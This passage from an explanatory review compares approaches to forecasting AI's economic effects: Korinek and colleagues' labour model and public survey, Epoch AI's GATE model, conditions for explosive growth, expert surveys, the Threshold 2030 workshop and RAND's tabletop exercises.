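| 0.75 | −2.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
| 0.9 | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

Economists disagree about the right value. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests about 0.9, but the wages of new hires adjust quickly. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect wages to fall faster when a shock is large and obviously permanent. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the estimate of "nearly one in five" much less certain than it sounds. The firmer result is that cognitive workers lose a great deal of income, through lower pay, unemployment or both.

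The speed of hiring outside cognitive work is another guess. In the extreme scenario, employers there advertise half of their missing positions each month, compared with a tenth in the modest scenario. If construction firms and hospitals took longer to expand, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be higher.

### What Americans expect

To compare their scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. They also said how much people would use AI for work it can do, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

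The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. About half of that use would replace workers. Someone who lost a job to AI would need around eight months to find a different kind of work, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

The economists calculated GDP and unemployment from the respondents' other answers rather than asking them to forecast either one. They converted each person's answers into parameters and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. In its public summary, Anthropic gives the GDP gain for a typical respondent as 10 percent. The figures probably differ because running the model once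 on the five median answers gives about 10 percent, whereas the paper reports the median of the separate results.

Respondents disagreed widely around the median. The answers of the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of people thought AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it at least halves the time. 39 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would be.

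The close match with the substantial scenario is also weaker evidence than it seems. The survey did not cover new tasks, the supply of capital or the speed at which wages adjust, so the economists used the substantial scenario's values for all three. Respondents estimated how much time today's AI saves, and the economists used those estimates as the gain per task in 2030, which left out any further improvement in AI that respondents expected.

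The estimates also depended on how the question was worded. Cognitive workers typically expected AI to handle 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied a figure of 71 percent for cognitive work. If the 27 percent figure is right, AI could affect 17 percent of all work in the economy, less than in even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know about parts of their jobs that no task list includes.

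### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the fall in demand that follows job losses. People who lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and may lay off more staff. Including this would raise unemployment and lower output, especially in the extreme scenario, where one worker in eight or nine is unemployed. The model also omits the response of governments and central banks, which would probably increase spending or cut interest rates. Spending on data centres is missing too, and it would add to output and jobs in the near term. According to Anthropic, several of the economists who reviewed the model wanted this last omission made clearer.

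The calculation also leaves out robots. If machines also did 48 percent of physical work, with the same gain per task, the one-line formula would give a productivity gain of 0.23 in the extreme scenario instead of 0.144. Output would be higher, but the labour share would be lower. The 34 percent wage rise outside cognitive work would shrink or disappear, because it occurs only if machines cannot do that work. Displaced office workers would also have fewer jobs to move into. The economists stop at 2030 largely because they doubt they can ignore robotics beyond then.

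Better research adds little to output. The model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so research grows when AI makes the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. If research stayed at that higher level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than without AI, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger.

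In the model, new ideas also don't improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of the effect of research as a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it was too low. A stronger effect would raise output, but adding it to the extreme scenario would count some of it twice, because the assumed gain per task of 0.80 already allows for AI that helps to improve AI.

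The model overstates the wages of people who change occupation. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. Studies of real layoffs find that displaced workers who get new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. Including these losses would lower the projected wages of workers who move, even if GDP hardly changed.

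Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. If AI lets each lawyer do twice as much work and the price halves, a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 means that clients buy only about 40 percent more legal work, so the economy needs fewer lawyers. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients buy nearly three times as much and the number of lawyers grows. The calculation applies only where AI assists lawyers, because cheaper legal work creates no jobs for them if AI does all of it.

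## Models in which AI progress and economic growth drive each other

Korinek and colleagues choose how much work AI can do in 2030, and nothing in their model changes that figure. But AI companies pay for chips and researchers with money from customers and investors, so faster economic growth could also lead to better AI. Some researchers therefore build models in which AI progress and economic growth drive each other.

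Integrated assessment models join a technical or physical process to an economic model so that each affects the other. The name comes from climate economics, where production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages production. In the AI versions, investment improves AI, better AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment.

Tom Davidson published an early model of this kind in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson measured AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He set in advance how quickly spending on AI would rise.

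In March 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). It uses much of Davidson's description of AI but also calculates the spending. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules: AI development, automation and the wider economy.

### Investment buys effective compute

In GATE, one imaginary planner runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides world output, $110 trillion at the start, among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits the hardware between training new AI and running it. The planner knows how everything will turn out and picks the path that gives people the most benefit from consumption over the coming decades, discounted by 5 percent a year.

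In Epoch AI's model, a dollar's worth of hardware performs about 10^18 operations a year at the start of 2025. Hardware efficiency is then growing by 27.5 percent a year and software efficiency by 70 percent. Research keeps both growing, following a version of the semi-endogenous growth equation in which each improvement makes the next one harder. Hardware can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times.

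The planner cannot buy unlimited hardware at the normal price, because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, the average price of new hardware, as a multiple of the normal price, is

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

where x is the amount bought in a year as a share of the existing stock. Adding 10 percent to the stock costs about a third more than normal per chip. Adding 50 percent costs nearly four times the normal price, and adding 100 percent costs ten times.

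### Effective compute automates tasks

The second module turns effective compute into a share of all the tasks in the economy:

share of tasks AI can do = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute behind the best AI system. C₀ is the level at which AI begins to take over more tasks than in 2025, and T is the level at which it can do every task. Below C₀ the share stays at 0.1, and above T it is 1.

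T defaults to 10^36.5 operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that automation takes place over roughly the last 55 percent of the gap between the two, measured in factors of ten, which puts C₀ at about 10^30.6. From there, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15 percent of tasks, so AI with 10^33.5 could do a little over half of them.

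An AI system can also do harder tasks if it gets more computing power while it works, just as a chess program plays better when it can examine more moves. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in this computing power can replace a tenfold increase in training. Epoch AI caps this effect, so the extra computing power can make a system at most as capable as one with about 300 times the training.

Even after AI becomes able to do a task, the planner needs computing power to do it at scale. The planner runs "digital workers", each of which does as much as one person, and the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power as the easiest. At 2025 prices, the hardware for one digital worker would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest. Better hardware and software lower both costs.

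Some of the parameters with the largest effects have very little evidence behind them.

| Parameter | Default | Range users can choose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation (T) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | Spending on computing; a study of past automation |
| Part of the distance to T over which automation takes place | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Judgements about the next decade |
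| Maximum gain in software efficiency | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times | Several rough arguments |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Studies of capital and labour |

If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, which *GATE* puts at a factor of 100,000 per decade, the range for T alone moves the date of full automation by sixteen years. The default elasticity is about twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. It is probably too high, because it comes from estimates for capital and labour as a whole.

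### Automation raises output, which pays for more investment

The third module combines all tasks done by people or digital workers, then combines the result with capital. Because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Users can choose whether displaced workers move to those tasks immediately or stop working. The table shows the most that output could rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts and the capital stock stayed the same.

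| Share of tasks AI does | Displaced people stop working | Displaced people move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Most of the possible gain therefore comes late, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Once AI can do every task, the planner can add workers by building hardware, so growth no longer depends on the human population. Growth then levels off at a high rate rather than accelerating forever, because Epoch AI holds all technology outside AI constant.

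*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, reports that in the default run the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Most of this investment comes before AI produces much, because the planner foresees enormous returns. World output grows by 23 percent in 2027, a figure that met with disbelief on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The blog post *On not feeling the AGI* puts the default result at roughly 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Over a wider range of settings, Epoch AI found growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 percent during a decade or so of automation.

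Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion promised to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Epoch AI concluded that the world could be underinvesting by far more than Epoch had previously thought. Another explanation for the gap between the model's figure and actual investment is that real investors, unlike the model's planner, cannot be sure that enough computing power will automate every task. Companies also do not collect all the benefits of their own research.

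GATE has two optional additions that deal with these problems. In one, the planner counts only a fraction of the benefits of research, an eighth by default. In the other, the planner is unsure how far automation will go and learns from experience. The true path still always ends in full automation, so the planner's doubts can only delay it. To study an economy in which AI stops near human level and people keep some tasks permanently, a user would have to replace the automation rule.

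### When automated research makes growth explode

GATE's default run has very fast growth, but some economists ask whether growth could keep accelerating without limit, which they call explosive growth. In the equations, output or technology becomes infinite on a particular date, sometimes called a singularity, though something the equations leave out would stop the acceleration before then.

The simplest case is AI that does all the research on its own software, using a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth equation for software is then

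growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − d)

where S is software efficiency, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and d measures how much harder progress becomes as S rises. If λ is greater than d, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

*GATE* cites estimates of 0.4 for λ, from work on a chess program, and 0.32 for d. These values would make growth explosive, but only just. Each doubling of software efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 6 percent, for example from 70 to 74 percent a year. Starting from 70 percent, software would become infinitely efficient in 18 years. If efficiency could rise only 10,000-fold, as GATE assumes by default, it would reach that limit in about 9 years, compared with 13 years at a constant growth rate. These figures leave out any slowdown near the limit.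 Meeting the condition for an explosion can therefore make a fairly modest difference in practice. A large jump in research effort when AI takes over the research could matter more.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to several kinds of research that help each other, such as software and hardware. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. With only one kind of research, the condition for explosive growth can be written as

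λ × (a + b) > d

Here a is the percentage increase in research when a 1 percent improvement in technology makes AI researchers better or cheaper, and b is the percentage increase when the same improvement makes the economy larger. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. With the same λ and d as before, the first loop alone gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.16, both below the threshold of 0.32. Together they give 0.36, which is enough for growth to explode. A forecaster who studies each loop separately could miss this combined effect.

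In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. By contrast, Korinek and colleagues find a small effect from research, mostly because new ideas in their model do not improve AI.

It is uncertain whether the condition holds in reality. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating it with economic feedback as future work. Past data may also be a poor guide, because they come from a time when people did the research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models and found a more robust result, that growth rises dramatically when machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research speeds up this change but may not be enough on its own.

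### When tasks that stay human hold growth back

Research also consists of many tasks, and AI may not be able to do all of them. For example, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If research tasks are poor substitutes for each other, these decisions limit the pace of discovery.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which both production and research have such weak links. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. But if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In their other simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Incomes then become infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

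As in the example of the free tasks, the tasks left to people limit output, and how fast that limit rises helps explain both results. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises the limit by about 3 percent a year. Automating 10 percent raises it by 16 percent, and automating half raises it 2.7-fold. If automation stops with a tenth of tasks still left to people, output can rise to at most 27 times its original level unless people become more productive at those tasks.

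Human tasks therefore prevent explosive growth if their share stops falling before it reaches zero, or delay it if the share falls slowly. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks exist, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. They disagree with Jones and Tonetti more about how quickly the last tasks will be automated than about the mathematics. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about timing. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, while the paper predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to happen earlier.

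If the tasks that near-human-level AI leaves to people are essential in the way Jones and Tonetti assume, such AI could make the economy many times larger, but growth could not accelerate without limit until AI could do those tasks too. An explosion in software research could come sooner, because AI might automate every task in that field before it automates the rest of the economy. The explosion would raise GDP much more slowly until the improved AI took over other work.

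### A world of tools and a world of agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) estimates the value of AI autonomy by comparing two simulated economies. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do their jobs entirely, and people can run as many copies of it as their computing power allows. Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 many times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random.

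Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045, its GDP is on average about 3.6 times as large. A few runs in which Agent World ends up hundreds or thousands of times larger raise that average well above the typical result. The median difference of 2.6 points, sustained for twenty years, would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows faster because AI agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

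The most important parameters are the number of AI agents that a given amount of computing power can support and the rate of investment in computing. The share of the research workforce made up of AI agents also matters a great deal. When it is at least 90 percent, Agent World's advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045, whereas partial replacement brings much smaller gains. This fits the weak-link argument that most of the benefit comes when the last tasks are automated.

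Sytsma also calculates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on people's attitude to risk, to make up for its slower growth. This estimate is useful to a government considering limits on autonomous AI, but the comparison favours Agent World from the start. Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved AI safety, and leaves out the costs of the transition. Tool World grows more slowly largely because, by definition, the human population limits its research, so the direction of the result is unsurprising, as Sytsma acknowledges.

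### The charge of false precision

The economist Robert Pindyck has long criticised the climate models that GATE resembles. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he called them "close to useless" for analysing policy. He mainly objected to the damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into a loss of GDP. Modellers had little theory or data for large temperature rises, so they picked a convenient formula. The models' precise figures for the cost of carbon emissions therefore gave a false impression of knowledge.

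GATE's automation rule has the same role as the damage function, with even less evidence behind it. *GATE* describes its straight line, on a scale of factors of ten, as a simplification. If early tasks are harder to automate, the share of tasks AI can do might instead rise with the square of the distance covered. Both versions start at 10 percent and end at 100 percent, but halfway between them AI can do 55 percent of tasks on the straight line and 32.5 percent on the curve. If displaced people move to other tasks, the limit on output at that point is about twice as high on the straight line as on the curve. No data yet show which version is closer to the truth, because AI has not covered the distance.

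Correcting the rule would still leave problems with the model's structure. Epoch AI discusses several of them:

- The set of tasks is fixed. New work for people never appears, so the model probably exaggerates how completely AI replaces them.
- A single planner replaces competing companies, which probably makes investment too high and too well coordinated. The model also produces no wages, prices or interest rates, so economists cannot check it against financial markets.
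- Technology outside AI never improves. AI that could speed up medicine or materials science would add to growth, so this omission makes the forecasts too low.
- AI can do physical work without robots, and training never runs short of data. Both assumptions make automation too easy.

These errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Some physical limits could also arrive earlier than the model allows. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Under the default settings, full automation requires a training run of about 10^30 operations, even with software at its maximum efficiency and the greatest possible use of extra computing when the AI is working.

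Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions, and presents them as a description of how investment, automation and growth are likely to interact. Modellers can also reply to Pindyck that anyone who rejects the model still has to guess how they interact, usually without writing the guess down. With GATE, two people who disagree can change one assumption at a time and see which one causes their disagreement. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised how it connects AI and investment and expected it to have a real impact.

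The reply is convincing for some uses, such as learning that the ease of replacing one task with another matters greatly for growth and that slow chip production delays automation. But even a comparison depends on the parts of the model that are held fixed. If the automation rule has the wrong shape, the estimated cost of a policy that limits large training runs could be much too high or much too low. The exact growth rates deserve little weight because they depend on a guessed rule and an investment plan that nobody is following.

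Adding more realism would help only up to a point. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE leaves out regulation, law and social resistance, which would matter most if AI spread gradually. But Epoch AI warns that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that modellers who keep adding them may be steering the model towards a result they already find plausible. Pindyck's solution for climate policy was to ask experts directly for the probabilities of extreme outcomes, so that everyone could see the numbers were opinions.

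## Surveys, workshops and simulation exercises

Asking experts directly, as Pindyck proposed for climate policy, replaces a model's equations with human judgement. Researchers describe what AI can do, and respondents work out the consequences. Respondents can take account of regulation, politics and war, which GATE leaves out. But nobody can check their reasoning line by line, so the results depend heavily on who answers and how researchers word the questions.

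### What five groups expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the US public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The survey took about eight hours. For most results, Karger and colleagues combined the company staff and policy researchers into one group of AI experts.

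All respondents read three descriptions of what AI could do in 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people. They judged for themselves how widely people would use it.

| Scenario | Freelance programming | Robots | Probability (economists' average) | GDP growth per year, 2025–29 (economists' median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half the jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
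| Moderate | AI does almost all jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | AI is better than any freelancer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The rapid scenario goes somewhat beyond near-human-level AI. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

Respondents made conditional forecasts for each scenario, and also unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything they believe. The economists' median unconditional forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year, hardly more than the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. That looks odd next to their 61 percent probability of moderate or rapid progress, but it is close to the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by probability:

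0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Doubts about AI progress therefore explain little of the economists' caution. Even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their typical forecast would be only 3.3 percent. The next table gives each group's medians.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth 2025–29, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
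| GDP growth 2025–29, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation 2030, unconditional | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Labour force participation 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Labour force participation 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
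| Labour force participation 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for about 10 million of the people who would leave the labour force by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They compare this scenario with the slow one, where participation still falls to 59.2 percent, largely because the population is ageing. Participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario, which is roughly 11 million people in a population of about 270 million adults, and they round this down to 10 million.

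These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar conditions before. Economic growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and labor force participation was below 60 percent in the 1960s. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, a share they last held in 1939. No group's median forecast is close to the 30 percent annual growth that some researchers consider possible.

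Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues also report concerns about ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, economists expect people to use generative AI for only 24 percent of working hours in 2030, even though it would be better than people at most tasks. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

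The economists were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. They gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. For labour force participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario, the typical range was 45.5 to 61 percent. At the lower end, tens of millions more people would be out of the labour force than at the median of 55 percent, so a government that planned only for the median could be badly unprepared.

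Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Economists predicted that a federal job guarantee would raise participation more than any of the others, yet only 13.7 percent supported it, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. The policy most economists supported was retraining for displaced workers, at 71.8 percent. The two groups' economic forecasts differ much less than their views on policy, so better forecasts alone would probably not settle the policy debate.

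### What the experts disagree about

Two people can make different forecasts because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, into four parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

- Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise.
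- Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent otherwise.

On average, A expects growth of 4.4 percent and B expects 2.8 percent. If B adopted A's probability of rapid progress and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent, closing about two thirds of the gap. A and B therefore disagree mainly about the pace of AI. The table compares them with the real economists.

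| Share of total variance | A and B | Economists, GDP growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

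The economists disagree far more about the effects of a given level of AI than about the pace of progress. But most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Even if they all agreed on a growth forecast for 2030, more than four fifths of the variance would remain.

The economists disagree widely about the pace of AI progress. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 percent therefore raises the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. If they all expected growth of 10 percent in the rapid scenario, the same change would raise the forecast by about a full point.

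The result therefore applies to people with views like those of the panel. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham looked at a wider set of forecasts, including some from people in the AI industry who expect much faster growth, and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about AI.

The method has two weaknesses. Respondents may have imagined different AI from the same description, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about economics is really disagreement about AI. Their written explanations suggest this was a minor problem. The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. But the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so separating them would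 probably shift only one or two percentage points of the variance.

### Threshold 2030

In October 2024, thirty economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston for Threshold 2030, a two-day conference hosted by the research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus. They wrote descriptions of how a whole society might change, which surveys give people little opportunity to do. They also drew diagrams of cause and effect and made numerical forecasts. According to the *Conference Report*, the participants included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, the OECD and the United Nations.

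The organisers supplied three scenarios for 2030. In the first, AI is a better version of the language models of 2024 and still waits for instructions. In the second, which is closest to near-human-level AI, it outperforms people on 95 percent of well-defined tasks but handles broad responsibilities poorly. In the third, it outperforms people at all cognitive work.

Participants first wrote separately about life in each scenario. For the third, they projected unemployment as high as 40 percent, with governments paying everyone a basic income. Some described AI systems that draft most of the political agenda while people make only the critical decisions. Others discussed whether AI systems might acquire limited legal personality, as companies have, and what would happen to people whose sense of purpose came from work. Growth models do not cover these political and social questions.

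On the second day, five groups each chose an outcome, such as productivity or income inequality, and drew a diagram of what affects it. For example, a diagram might connect productivity to the regulation of AI in drug testing, and that regulation to the length of a typical clinical trial, which researchers can measure. The groups also predicted some measurable quantities, assuming the third scenario had happened.

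A diagram like this is a model without numbers on its arrows. It doesn't show how large an effect is, but it can show what a numerical model has left out. Korinek and colleagues, for instance, represent AI adoption by a single number, whereas the group that studied adoption divided it into access to AI, regulation, cost and the practical difficulty of putting AI to use. A modeller could estimate each of these separately.

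The numerical forecasts were much less dramatic than the written worlds. Participants expected 9 percent fewer programmers and 6 percent more physicians in 2030, a small rise in global unemployment, and no change in workers' share of income. These forecasts can be consistent with the written worlds, because the organisers asked participants what they themselves expected, without assuming any of the scenarios. Suppose unemployment would be 40 percent in the third scenario and 5 percent otherwise. Someone who gave the third scenario a 5 percent chance would have a mean forecast of 6.75 percent, but their median forecast would stay close to 5 percent. Because unlikely disasters have little effect on medians, organisers of such workshops should also ask participants how likely they think each scenario is.

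Participants debated whether the labour share would rise or fall by 2030 and converged on little change, pointing out that it had stayed fairly flat even as the internet spread. The argument is reasonable, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately, because they had just spent two days together.

### Playing through a crisis

Political and military consequences may depend on a few decisions that officials make under pressure. Formal models describe such decisions poorly, so some researchers have people act them out. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put participants in a simulated meeting of senior US security officials. Girven, who describes the series for RAND, reports that the organisers had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. The sessions last two hours each and total more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about thirteen players per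 session.

The first published results, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, come from six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It has two turns:

1. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and participants consider options from their staffs before recommending a response to the president.
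2. A leading US company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

Much of the discussion was about whether to believe these claims. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess for itself what an AI system could do and whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Many favoured investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulation. They also considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

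Participants who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up US development or slow China's. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

These findings help interpret Fearon's model of war, in which a state may attack early if it expects a rival's AI to shift the balance of power. Before anyone could verify that the AI existed, participants in the exercise had to decide how large and lasting such a shift would be. A company's exaggerated claim could therefore increase the risk of war even if the technology had changed very little.

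The exercise cannot show how likely any of this is, because six sessions are too few to estimate probabilities and the players risked nothing by being bold. The organisers also scripted the moves of China and the company, so the sessions give no evidence about how either would respond to US decisions. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and the design is much better suited to finding gaps in a government's plans than to forecasting.

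The results may also depend on who plays. RAND has since used the same method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials acted as cabinet members. Running the same scenario with officials from several countries would help separate reactions to AI from national habits of policymaking.

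### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and 147 (3 percent) completed it. After eligibility checks, 121 remained. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel prize winners and other well-known names. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only 35 percent were from North America, although the questions were about the US economy.

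The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region, and this did not change the main conclusions. But weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, and economists willing to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may view it differently from those who declined. Threshold 2030 had the same problem with a smaller group, since people who think AI will hardly matter have little reason to attend a conference on its effects.

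Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may also have affected the answers. Respondents saw charts of past growth and participation next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have drawn forecasts towards the past. They could test this by hiding the charts from half the respondents. A forecast that resembles the past is not necessarily wrong, though, because history is also evidence.

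A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the main survey did, but made similar economic forecasts. Anchoring could explain this, as could a sincere belief that even rapid AI progress has modest economic effects.

Wording can have a much larger effect. In 2023 Katja Grace and others surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation. The questionnaire defined both milestones by what machines could do and told respondents to ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues explain the later date as including the time needed for deployment. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that are better at every task should already be able to do every occupation. Most of the 69-year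 gap therefore seems to come from whether the question made people think of tasks or of jobs.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, or for its chance of happening by a given year. The dates had also moved since a survey one year earlier, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for labour. Anyone who uses such a date to estimate when wages or pensions will come under pressure should check what respondents were asked.

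### Checking judgement and models against each other

Simple accounting can show when separate forecasts are inconsistent. Output growth equals growth in labour productivity (output per hour) plus growth in hours worked. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecasts for 2030 are 3.3 percent for output growth and 3.2 percent for productivity growth, so hours would have to rise slightly. But the predicted fall in participation would shrink the labour force by about 1.1 percent a year if the adult population stayed the same. For all three forecasts to hold, the adult population would have to grow by more than 1 percent a year, or people with jobs would have to work longer hours. Such population growth is hard to reconcile with the ageing and falling immigration that some of the economists expected.

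The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so it is possible that no economist made this mistake. But readers may wrongly treat the medians as a description of one possible economy.

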